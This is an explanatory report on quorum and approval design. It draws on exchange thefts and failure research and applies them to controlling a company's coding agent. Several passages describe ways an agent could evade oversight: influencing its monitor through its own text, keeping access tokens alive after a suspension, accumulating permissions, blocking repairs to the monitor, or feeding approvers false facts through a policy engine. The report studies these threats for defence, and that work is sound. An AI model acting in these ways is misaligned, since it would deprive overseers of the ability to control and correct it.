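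Like the message that Bybit's executives signed in 2025, the authorization changed control. It moved no money itself, but it went through a service that existed to make payments. Binance is now reviewing its "signing policy coverage", which suggests that its signers lacked a rule against such messages.

An alert about large transfers did not prevent any of this. Binance does not say when the alert came, but its account places the alert before the bitcoin transfer and the fifty authorizations, so people were already investigating while the signers kept producing signatures for the attackers.

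### Permissions that outlasted the halt

Binance suspended withdrawals, but this affected only its own software. The authorization was on the blockchain, where the attackers could use it without another signature from Binance. They used it to move 780 million USDC, and then 43 million more, out of a second account whose rules allowed the first wallet to spend its funds. Meanwhile, Binance's operations kept sending money into the captured wallet. Donnelly notes that changing the keys would not have helped, because only a new authorization signed with the same key could cancel the old one.

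Binance attributes part of the delay to how it held that key. It used multi-party computation, the general technique behind threshold signatures, so the key existed only as shares on several machines, and nobody could retrieve a complete key to sign a cancellation. The team had to develop a special procedure, which cleared the authorization at 00:10 on 30 October, about four hours after the first transfer.

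The delay probably arose partly because Binance no longer trusted the service that normally sent requests to the signers and had no other route ready for this kind of message. The shares don't fully explain the delay, because the attackers had obtained fifty authorizations signed with the same shares. Signing a cancellation in advance would have been awkward, because it must also carry the wallet's next transaction number. But a custodian can build a separately controlled second route to its signers and rehearse using it before an emergency.

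The company could run into the same problem when it suspends its agent. If the agent has created an access token or scheduled a nightly job, it will keep working after the suspension. The security staff need a list of every permission that would outlast a suspension and who can revoke each one.

Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total. Donnelly estimated that the attackers held another $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. Binance promised to cover the whole loss and had replaced all the missing assets by 13 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026). AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation.

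The blockchain confirms the transfers, but the account of what happened inside Binance comes from Binance. On 24 November, the exchange announced independent reviews by the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. Verichains had reported flaws in threshold-signature libraries in 2023. iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026) describes the firms' task as checking the current infrastructure and assessing how well it would withstand future attacks. Binance had already rebuilt parts of that infrastructure, so the reviews may not establish how the theft happened. Binance had not disclosed any results by 26 November.

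### The Bitget theft five weeks earlier

Bitget, another exchange, lost about $387.5 million on 25 September 2026. *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the money came from hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, and warm wallets, which exchanges usually keep under tighter restrictions. *Bitget Says Initial Investigation Found No Private-Key Compromise* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an earlier count of $351.6 million.

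FintecDaily's *Bitget遭3.88亿美元黑客攻击* (2026) summarises a livestream in which Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, and a colleague explained the theft about 36 hours after it happened. The attackers exploited an unknown flaw in another company's security product to obtain genuine staff credentials. They used these to log in, reached the service behind the wallets, and wrote withdrawal commands directly into it, past the point where Bitget checked withdrawals for risk. They deleted each command after the transfer. Bitget said that no private keys had leaked.

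The theft from Bitget began at 2:31 a.m. Singapore time with two transfers too small to trigger an alarm. Larger transfers started at 2:58. Seven minutes later, a system that compares separate sets of records found a large discrepancy, and Bitget's risk system automatically blocked withdrawal requests. Transfers still continued until 4:09, and seven more, worth about $28 million, went out between 4:55 and 5:23. Bitget shut down its signing machines at 5:44.

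This is Bitget's own early account, but the sequence closely resembles Binance's. Both exchanges blocked the route customers use while the attackers were using another. A stop control works better at the signers because every request for a new signature has to pass through them, although at Binance even that would have left the authorization in force. Reconciliation worked because the money was still missing when Bitget compared its records, even though the attackers could delete their commands.

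### Binding each signature to a recorded intent

Syed and colleagues designed their proposal, the Intent-Bound Withdrawal Authorization Protocol, to stop an intruder who controls the withdrawal software from getting a signature for a payment that no customer requested. They wrote it after Binance's first notices and before its fuller report, and they do not claim that it would have prevented the theft.

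The protocol relies on a signed record of what the customer wants, called the intent. A withdrawal goes through these steps:

1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, currency and network. An independent service, the intent authority, signs a record of these details and sends it directly to the programs that check requests for the signers. The withdrawal software never gets a chance to alter it.
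2. The withdrawal software builds the transaction. A checking program decodes the exact bytes that the signers would sign and compares every effect with the customer's record. If anything differs, or the program cannot interpret some part, it holds the transaction.
3. The checking program obtains fresh evidence that the software making the request is an approved version.
4. The checking program asks a separate record-keeper, the state authority, to reserve the payment. In one indivisible step, the state authority marks the intent as used and charges the payment to every budget that applies.
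5. Each signer compares the reservation with the transaction as it has decoded it. It computes the hash itself instead of accepting one from the withdrawal software, and only then signs.

The withdrawal software then sends the signed transaction to the blockchain. At Binance, the first XRP payments would have failed at the second step, because no customer's intent matched them. The EIP-7702 authorizations would also have failed there, if the checking program had recognised them. In this protocol, the credentials for routine withdrawals can never approve a delegation, a change of ownership or an upgrade, even if it moves no money. These administrative acts go through a separate path with its own approvals.

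Syed and colleagues also restrict what automated detectors may do. An alert about odd behaviour can pause a request or send it for review, but a low risk score cannot make up for a missing intent or an exhausted budget. This rule suits the company's monitor because the agent's own text can influence it. If that text leads the monitor to rate a request as harmless, the request avoids a pause but still needs an intent and enough budget.

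### Five assumptions and three propositions

The protocol's guarantees depend on five assumptions, each of which the company could break without noticing.

1. **The intent authority is honest.** It must confirm the details of each payment with the customer and correctly certify that the customer has the money. An ordinary login is not enough, because it doesn't tie the customer's consent to a particular payment.
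2. **Every group of signers able to produce a signature includes honest enforcement of the rules.** If an old recovery tool can reach enough signers without the check, the assumption fails.
3. **The state authority keeps reliable records.** It must process reservations as if they arrived one at a time and remember them after a crash.
4. **The decoder is right about what a transaction does.** Each blockchain needs its own decoder, and overlooked instructions could have effects that the customer never approved.
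5. **Separate people and credentials govern the rules.** This covers policy versions, larger budgets, the list of signers, recovery, and refilling the wallets.

A shared administrator account would undo this separation. The attack on Binance went through the computers of two engineers on the same team, so separate servers would add little protection if that team administered all of them.

Given these assumptions, Syed and colleagues argue for three propositions. The first, **intent preservation**, is that an intruder in the withdrawal software can't get a signature for a transaction that goes beyond what the customer authorized, unless the cryptography fails. They reason that such a signature would require a forged intent, a wrong decoding, or a set of signers that skipped the check, and the assumptions rule out all three.

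**Single economic admission** means each intent can lead to at most one transaction. If the intruder submits the same intent twice at the same moment, the state authority handles one request first and marks the intent as used, so the second request cannot reserve another payment.

The third proposition, **fixed-epoch exposure**, is that total charges stay within the budget throughout an epoch, a period with a fixed set of budgets. This is because the total starts below the limit and the state authority admits a new charge x only if U + x ≤ B, where U is the amount already charged and B is the budget. The proposition holds even if the intent authority is dishonest, as long as the budget's own records are sound.

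The first proposition nearly restates its assumptions, and Syed and colleagues have not machine-checked the arguments. The proposition still helps an investigator, because it leaves only a few places where a successful attack could have got through.

### What the tests covered

Syed and colleagues tested part of the design in a small program on one computer. They generated 1,200 bad requests, 100 of each of twelve kinds, including changed recipients, reused intents and disguised delegations. The program rejected them all and accepted all 3,000 valid requests, with a median time of about a quarter of a millisecond per valid request.

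To test the budget, the researchers sent 64 requests at once, each requiring 20 units, against a limit of 100. In each of 20 trials, the program admitted exactly five requests and reserved all 100 units. The researchers also removed seven checks one at a time and sent a request designed to exploit each gap. Every request got through, including a forbidden delegation with a genuine signature from the intent authority, so each check had been blocking a request that the others missed.

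In the most informative test, the attacker had the intent authority's key. The program could no longer distinguish false intents from real ones, so it admitted malicious payments until the budget ran out. With a limit of 100 units, the attacker obtained 90, and the other 10 went to reserved fees. With limits of 250 and 500, the attacker obtained 225 and 450.

These results show that the program follows its own rules, but not that an exchange would be safe. The tests used invented records instead of real blockchain transactions. They did not include customer confirmation, hardware evidence, a state authority spread over several machines, or threshold signing. The quarter-millisecond figure excludes networking and signing, which would probably take most of the time in a real system. The bad requests came from a fixed list, while a capable attacker would study the checks and look for something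 the list missed.

### Budgets as a limit on loss

A budget still works after other defences have failed, but flaws in its design can defeat it. Suppose 100 units remain and two requests for 60 arrive together. If the program checks both before deducting either, it approves both and 120 units leave. The program has to check and deduct in one step. An exchange can make the same error on a larger scale by giving each of its regional systems the full limit. It has to either keep one shared count, which makes busy systems wait for each other, or divide the limit into parts that add up to no more than the whole.

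Budget capacity also should not be restored merely because a payment appears to have failed, since someone may still hold the signed transaction and send it later. Binance's last unauthorized transfer was pending on the network for some time before it became final. Syed and colleagues keep counting a payment against the budget until there is definite evidence that the transaction has settled or never can.

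A per-period limit also does not cap the total loss. A budget of 100 units an hour allows 2,400 a day, and a thief who spends the full budget just before and just after the hour can take 200 within minutes. Automatic refills of a small online wallet have a similar effect, so Syed and colleagues require separate approval for them.

A budget limits only what someone has decided to count. If Binance had set a budget for the value leaving its largest Ethereum wallet through signed payments, the fifty authorizations would have used none of that budget, because none of them moved any money.

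The company can use budgets to limit harms that add up. It might cap how many customer records its agent reads in a day, how many servers it changes, or how much computing it buys. These caps would contain the damage from an agent that has gone wrong without anyone noticing. They are little use against control-changing acts, because a single deletion of the log or edit to the policy rules may be enough to cause the harm.

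### Facts, rules and signers in a policy engine

The company's policy engine has the same weakness as a signing service. It applies its rules exactly, but it bases its decisions on facts from other programs, some of which the agent may control. In the WazirX theft of 2024, the wallet provider checked legitimate details against its policy but signed something else with its key. An auditor who reads only the rules would miss this kind of failure, because the rules may be sound.

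| Rule | Fact the engine needs | Source the agent could influence | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may deploy only to test servers | Which server the command will affect | A label in the agent's request | The address in the command, looked up in a list that operations staff maintain |
| A release needs passing tests | The test results | A report in the agent's working folder | A signed result from a test server that the agent cannot change |
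| The agent may email at most 50 customers a day | How many it has emailed | A counter on the agent's server | The mail server's own count |

Where possible, the engine should work out an act's effects from the exact command that will run. If it cannot tell what a command does, it should hold the request, as Syed and colleagues' decoder does. This will block some legitimate work. In their tests, one request in ten carried out-of-date evidence but was otherwise valid, and the program held exactly those requests. The company will see the same effect whenever a source of facts breaks down, and managers will then be tempted to let the engine assume that any missing facts are favorable.

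Intent is harder to record for an agent than for a bank or an exchange. A customer can state the recipient and amount of a payment, but an engineer may tell the agent only to "fix the failing backup", and the agent then runs several hundred commands that nobody will confirm one by one. If the company can describe the result beforehand, such as installing a particular build of the monitor, it can match the agent's acts to a recorded intent. Otherwise, it has to rely on general rules and budgets.

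**Changing the rules.** The programs that send requests to the policy engine should not be able to edit its rules or raise its budgets. If the agent restores a server from last month's backup, for instance to repair a fault, it may also restore last month's rules and undo a restriction that three approvers signed last week. Syed and colleagues therefore want the policy history to move only forward. The company could number each approved version and have the engine's signers refuse any version numbered lower than the latest they have seen, provided they store that latest number outside the backup.

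If five approvers all sign because the policy engine reports "all checks passed", an agent that controls the engine can deceive all five at once. To prevent this, every group of three approvers must include at least one who checks the request using facts that did not come through the engine.

In a three-of-five scheme, at least three approvers must check for themselves. If only two do, the other three form a quorum that will sign anything. With three checkers, every quorum includes at least one. In general, a scheme that requires signatures from *t* of *n* approvers needs *n* − *t* + 1 checkers, plus one more for each checker whom the agent might corrupt or deceive. A company that wants to withstand one such failure in a three-of-five scheme therefore needs four checkers.

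Even then, the company has to find every way to obtain a usable signature. Syed and colleagues' inventory includes backup recovery, vendor maintenance, emergency procedures, upgrades, and any interface that signs a bare hash without access to the transaction behind it. Engineers can start from the key and list every program and account that can request its use. The agent could compile the list faster, but someone else would have to check it for omissions.

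## Choosing the number of approvers and finding what they share

Once the company has listed every program and account that can use its approvers' keys, it can estimate how much protection it gets from requiring three signatures out of five. That protection depends less on the two numbers than on whether one event can affect several approvers at once.

### What *t* and *n* determine

If a change needs signatures from *t* of *n* approvers, an attacker needs *t* compromised approvers to get a harmful change approved. An approver is compromised if the attacker can obtain their signature by stealing a key, controlling a device or deceiving a person. Blocking a good change takes *n* − *t* + 1 approvers, because that leaves only *t* − 1 to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both numbers are three. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a harmful change needs all five approvers, but any one of them can block every change.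 Blocking matters to the company because an agent might gain from it, for example by delaying the repair of a hole in the monitor.

Approvers also fall ill, travel and lose their keys. To compare the rules, suppose for illustration that at any given moment each approver has a 0.05 chance of being compromised and a 0.1 chance of being unreachable, independently of the others. There are ten ways to pick three approvers from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.00113. Adding the chances of four and five gives 0.00116 for three or more.

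| Rule | Compromised approvers needed to approve a harmful change | Compromised approvers needed to block a good one | Chance of a false approval | Chance of reaching enough approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.00116 | 0.991 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.00003 | 0.919 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.590 |

Requiring four of five approvers instead of three makes a false approval about 39 times less likely, but raises the chance of reaching too few approvers from under 1 percent to 8 percent. The fourth signature is worthwhile only if a false approval would cost the company more than about 65 times as much as a delay. For the fifth, a false approval would have to cost more than 11,000 times as much. This supports asking for three signatures on a repair to the monitor, which may be urgent, and four on a change to the approver list, which can usually wait until someone returns from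 holiday.

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) expresses the same trade-off as a formula. The owner of bitcoin worth V chooses a threshold τ, the fraction of keys that must sign, so 3-of-5 gives τ = 0.6. The owner can gather enough signatures with probability p, and a thief can with probability q. An owner who cannot reach the threshold loses everything. If both can reach it, each has an equal chance of getting the money in the model. The expected loss is therefore V(1 − p) + Vpq/2.

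Ray and Saraswathi assume that both probabilities fall as the threshold τ rises, with p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2. The larger *a* is, the faster a rising threshold locks out the owner, and *b* does the same for the thief. The loss is smallest at τ = √((b − a)/ab). With their example values of a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is about 0.77, so 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5. The model also implies that someone who moves keys into a safe should raise the threshold, although lowering it may seem natural, because the safe makes each extra signature harder for the thief to get but barely affects the owner.

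The curves are convenient guesses. With b = 2.5, the thief's probability becomes negative once the threshold passes about 0.89. The model also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because the fraction is the same, a simplification that Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge. But more approvers do help if they fail independently. With the company's illustrative figures, the chance of a false approval is 0.007 for 2-of-3 and 0.00009 for 4-of-6, and the larger group is also slightly easier to reach.

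Ray and Saraswathi also let the threshold change over time. A company treasury might require approval from two of three executives for a year, then from any one of them, and after five years from only the chairman, so that lost keys never lock up the money for good. In their model, the threshold should fall over time if thieves' chances shrink, and rise if thieves gain access faster than the owner loses it. An agent that collects permissions year after year looks more like a thief whose access grows, so the company shouldn't let its threshold fall. A falling threshold would also reward an agent for delaying a decision until fewer people had to agree.

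### One failure that reaches everyone

These figures all assume that the approvers fail independently. Suppose instead that all five log in through one system, and whoever takes over that system can sign as any of them. If the chance of a takeover is 0.01, the risk of a false approval under 3-of-5 becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 0.0111, nearly ten times the risk with independent failures.

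Adding approvers barely reduces the risk when they all share a login system. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 lowers it only from 0.0111 to 0.0100, and no larger group will bring it below 0.01. Without the shared login system, the same move would cut the risk by a factor of about 35.

Reducing the number of approvers the login system reaches works much better. If it reaches only two of the five, an attacker who takes it over still needs one of the other three, and the total risk is 0.0026. If it reaches three, the risk is 0.0111 again, because three approvers are a quorum. The company should therefore try to ensure that every shared component reaches fewer than *t* approvers. With five approvers and a threshold of three, that takes three login systems, because splitting five people between two systems puts at least three on one of them. If each of the three systems has its own 0.01 chance of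 takeover, the total risk is 0.0044.

The risk from shared components also adds up. If five components each reach all the approvers and each has a 0.01 chance of being taken over, the risk under 3-of-5 is about 0.05, the same as the example's chance of a single approver being compromised.

Nuclear engineers faced this problem because one flood or maintenance error can disable all of a power station's backup pumps and generators. In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model of such common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all similar components together, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability Q, the whole group fails with probability at least βQ, however many components it has.

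Engineers often start with a β of about 0.1 when they have no better data. For approvers with Q = 0.05, this means 0.005 for shared failures and 0.045 for separate ones. The risk of a false approval is then 0.0058 under 3-of-5 and 0.0050 under 5-of-9. Halving β would reduce this risk more than hiring four more approvers.

Engineers estimate β from maintenance records or by scoring how far components differ in location, design and maintenance crew. The company can use the same criteria, but not the values. Those values are based on accidents, whereas an intruder would deliberately look for a weakness that the approvers share, so they would probably make β too low for the company. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is too pessimistic for a login system that only two of the approvers use. Later models give separate probabilities to failures of two, three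 or more components.

### Whether separate work fails separately

Approvers that use different devices and programs may not fail independently. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption of independence in N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. If three such programs each failed independently once in a thousand cases, two or more would fail together only about three times in a million.

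*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The specification was careful because an earlier project had exposed its ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

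Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed at once. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases of two or more programs failing together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's work contained several. Knight and Leveson suggest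 that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described the work inaccurately.

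Four decades later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Most of the shared failures came from a single mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

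Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the highest from 10,469 to 419. The 95th and 99th percentiles for the groups were also 419. One would expect this pattern if voting removes faults found in one program but leaves a fault that many programs share.

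This result applies directly if the company's agent writes three versions of the program that checks signatures. Together they will probably be more reliable than one, but by less than multiplying their small failure probabilities would imply, and they won't help if the agent is the threat. The result may also apply to human approvers. Three engineers who review the same change to the monitor could easily overlook the same difficult line, even if nobody has tampered with their laptops. AI approvers may share errors too.

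Testing can't rule out such overlaps when the claimed risk is tiny. In the example, the predicted rate under 5-of-5 is one false approval in about three million trials, far more than any company could run. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. An auditor should therefore treat a figure like 0.0000003 as the result of an assumption.

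### What different operating systems share

A more practical question is how much the company would gain by giving the approvers laptops with different operating systems. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 2,270 security flaws reported between 1994 and 2011 in 11 operating systems and counted how many affected both systems in each pair. They also counted the flaws that would remain on a stripped-down server that had no extra applications or remote logins and that an attacker could reach only over a network.

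| Pair | Flaws in each system | Shared flaws | Shared flaws on the stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

Related operating systems shared many flaws because they reuse code. Windows 2008 shared 84 percent of its known flaws with Windows 2003. Unrelated systems shared very few, and about a third of the 55 pairs had none in common on the stripped-down server. A few flaws still affected unrelated systems. One, in the code that manages internet connections, affected six of the 11 systems, though it only let attackers make a machine unavailable.

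Garcia and colleagues' conclusion favours using different machines. An attacker who discovers a new flaw can use it against every identical machine with little extra effort. If the machines differ, the attacker needs a separate flaw for each, and a supplier may repair the first before the attacker finds the last. This advantage may be shrinking. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026) notes that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws, which gives suppliers less time to repair them.

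The counts may understate the risk because they cover only reported flaws and miss the unknown ones that a capable attacker would prefer. They may also overstate it, because Garcia and colleagues assumed that one attack works on every system with the same flaw, although an attacker may need to write a separate version for each.

Products with different names can also share many flaws. In *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019) studied more than 2,500 flaws from late 2011 to late 2017. About 40 percent of the flaws in the products they examined from Ubuntu, Red Hat and Novell were in Linux kernels, the core code that all three build on. They also found that most new flaws in older versions of an operating system were present in the latest versions. The company would therefore gain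 much more from mixing Windows and Linux laptops than from mixing two kinds of Linux or two versions of Windows.

### The Parity wallets and the KelpDAO bridge

Any quorum relies on code to count the signatures, and Porechna notes that everyone has to trust that code. The Parity wallets lost their signature-counting code in an accident in November 2017.

Each of these multisignature wallets held its own coins and list of owners but called a shared library contract for most of its rules, including the one that counted signatures. Nobody had assigned the library an owner. A user claimed ownership, apparently without understanding what the contract was, and deleted it. That disabled 587 wallets, whose coins were then worth roughly $150 million.

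The owners still had their keys and were willing to sign, but no number of signatures could move the money. By the arithmetic above, blocking a 3-of-5 wallet takes three compromised approvers, but these funds were frozen without any. According to Parity, a contributor had suggested a change in August that would have closed the gap, but the company regarded it as a convenience. The company with the coding agent would face a similar problem if it lost the one program that verifies approvals, so it should keep a tested copy where neither the agent nor the usual administrators can delete it.

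Approvers can also rely on the same source of information. On 18 April 2026, thieves took 116,500 rsETH tokens, worth about $292 million, from a bridge belonging to KelpDAO. The bridge released tokens on Ethereum when a verifier confirmed that a matching message had come from another blockchain. LayerZero Labs ran the verifier as a group of signing servers, and a contract on Ethereum checked that enough of them had signed. The servers got their data about the other blockchain from computers called RPC nodes, some of which LayerZero ran itself.

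LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to 6 March, when someone tricked a developer on the team that ran these nodes into downloading malicious code. The attackers copied the developer's session keys, which keep a user logged in, and entered LayerZero's cloud systems from 30 March. They altered two of the nodes to give false answers to the verifier and true ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On 18 April they flooded the outside providers' nodes with traffic. The signing service then relied entirely on the two altered nodes, and its servers signed for a transfer that had never happened. Investigators found no evidence that any signing key had leaked.

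The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) described the two nodes as "independent" and "running on separate clusters without direct connection to each other". The full report adds that the clusters were in different regions. But one developer's session keys gave access to both clusters, so separating the nodes by location and network did not stop someone with those keys from changing both.

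More signing servers would not have helped, because they would have queried the same nodes, much as Bybit's executives all read the same altered web page. The monitoring did not help either, because the attackers knew which requests came from it. The company could make a similar mistake if its approvers and its monitor read one copy of the log, since an agent able to alter that copy would mislead them all. A safer check would fetch the same facts by another route, under an identity the agent cannot recognize.

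The failover was as damaging as the false answers. When the outside nodes stopped responding, the service kept signing with fewer sources instead of refusing. LayerZero now requires several independent sources to agree, with different providers, hosting and locations. An attacker may still be able to flood enough sources to stop the signing. The company should accept that risk for actions that change controls, because a late change to the monitor usually does less harm than a false one.

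KelpDAO and LayerZero disagreed about who was responsible for the theft. The bridge had once required two verifiers, but KelpDAO had reduced this to one, LayerZero's. LayerZero initially blamed that choice and said its protocol had worked as intended. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero had approved the arrangement, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that LayerZero apologised for its communication three weeks after the theft.

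Both parties contributed to the loss. A second verifier would probably have prevented it, but only if that verifier had read the other blockchain through different nodes. Reducing the number of verifiers from two to one was also a change to the controls. LayerZero now advises having several independent signers approve any such change, and it does not allow its own verifier to be the only one.

### Finding what the approvers share

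Approvers of an AI system's controls usually work for one employer and use its standard equipment, so they have more in common than the owners of a cryptocurrency wallet might. Their employer would probably find that they share at least five dependencies.

| Shared dependency | What could happen | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, the service that logs employees in | Whoever controls it can log in as any approver, and an outage locks everyone out | Have approvers sign with hardware keys that work without the company login |
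| Cloud account | Its administrator can alter the approval service, the verifying program and their backups | Run the verifying program in a separate account with different administrators |
| Device management, which installs software on staff laptops | One command can change what every approver sees | Keep signing devices out of it, or manage them in groups smaller than *t* |
| Build system | It can put the same hidden change into every approver's signing tool | Build the tool on a second system and compare the results |
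| Supplier of keys, laptops or security software | One flaw or bad update affects every approver | Use several suppliers and install updates on different days |

Suppliers deserve particular attention because their failures, though rare, are large. Deloitte Tohmatsu counted only 17 third-party breaches in its data on cryptocurrency attacks since 2023, yet they ranked high by amount lost. A supplier can also block a quorum by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If all five approvers had used CrowdStrike's software on Windows laptops, the crash might have stopped all of them from signing that morning.

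To find less obvious dependencies, the company can trace each approver's path from receiving a request to signing it. This includes the laptop, the login, the page that shows the change, the hardware key, and the source of any facts the approver checks. For each item, the company should record who can change it, who can reset its password, and what takes over if it fails. The KelpDAO nodes would have looked separate on a list of machines, but this record would have shown the same developer's name beside both.

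Under 3-of-5, an attacker who controls anything on three of the lists can approve a change, and if that component breaks, it can block one. Under 4-of-5, a component must be on four lists for an attacker to approve a change through it, but its failure can block a change if it is on only two. The company should also check the lists for its own agent, which may appear on all five if it maintains the build system or the settings for staff laptops.

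Removing a shared dependency is usually better than adding copies of it. Using three login systems for the five approvers would lower the example's risk from 0.0111 to 0.0044, but staff would have to maintain two unfamiliar systems. If they did this badly and each approver's own chance of being compromised doubled to 0.1, the total risk would be 0.0144, higher than with one shared system. Hardware keys that need no login avoid this trade-off, but they don't make the approvers fully independent, because all five may still read changes on the same web page.

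### The internet's root-key ceremonies

The domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, has depended on a quorum since 2010. Its records carry digital signatures so computers can detect forged addresses, and the signatures form a chain that leads back to one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, uses this key about four times a year in scripted ceremonies that anyone can watch online.

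ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three must take part to activate a module. The smart cards that activate the modules stay in deposit boxes inside a safe. The officers hold the keys to their boxes, while ICANN's staff control the building and the safe, so that neither group should be able to sign without the other. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and recovering a backup takes five of them.

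With the illustrative probabilities used above, 3-of-7 gives a 0.9998 chance of reaching enough officers and a 0.0038 chance that three are compromised. The chance of compromise is about three times as high as for 3-of-5, because a thief has more officers to choose from but still needs only three. ICANN makes up for this with the safes, the cameras and the division between officers and staff, which the formula doesn't include.

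Even a quorum prepared long in advance can be unable to act if a lock fails. On 11 February 2020, the day before an ICANN signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that they could not open one of the safes. The officers were available but could not reach what they needed. ICANN held the ceremony on 16 February, after locksmiths had opened the safe. The delay did not harm internet users because each ceremony normally produces signatures for the following quarter.

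A few weeks later, the pandemic made nearly all the officers unreachable at once, which would have been almost impossible if each had an independent 0.1 chance of being unreachable. Several sent their box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags and watched the April ceremony by video. ICANN signed enough material for three quarters instead of one, so nobody would have to travel again soon. This kept the system running, but ICANN's staff briefly held both the safe and the officers' keys, and the separation between the two groups depended on seals, video and witnesses.

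The equipment had a shared supplier too. ICANN generated a new root key in 2023 but paused the planned switch to it when the maker of its security modules decided to stop producing them. Keeping the key at two sites on opposite coasts had protected it from earthquakes and fires, but both sites used that maker's modules.

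## When some approvers are AI models

The company with the coding agent could make its quorum easier to reach by giving some of the five keys to AI models, which are always available. Each model would review a change and sign or refuse, and the verifying program would count its signature like an engineer's. But three signatures from models give less protection than they appear to if the models tend to make the same mistakes, and researchers have measured this tendency repeatedly since 2025.

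### Why organizations let models review

Coding agents write more code than people can read carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. It also reports that the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computing it took to write the code.

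Models also notice things that people miss. When Anthropic had a team of agents review nearly every code change, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, and a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At that price, a model could review the company's five weekly control-changing edits for at most $125 a week. Removing the three human reviewers from those edits would save only 7.5 hours of their time over the same week.

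The best evidence for AI approvers comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check by a model blocked 89 percent of them. As the testers tired, their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed flat.

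The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they clicked through many small requests. An approver who reads one change to the monitor a day should do much better than 13.6 percent. Still, the gap is so wide that the company would be foolish to leave models out of its reviews altogether.

### What would make several models count as several parties

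If the company gives a key to each of three copies of one model, the verifying program counts three approvers, but a change that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Like human approvers, models count as separate parties only if different administrators control their keys and they get their facts from different sources. They must also make their mistakes mostly on different changes, and one model's verdict must not influence another's.

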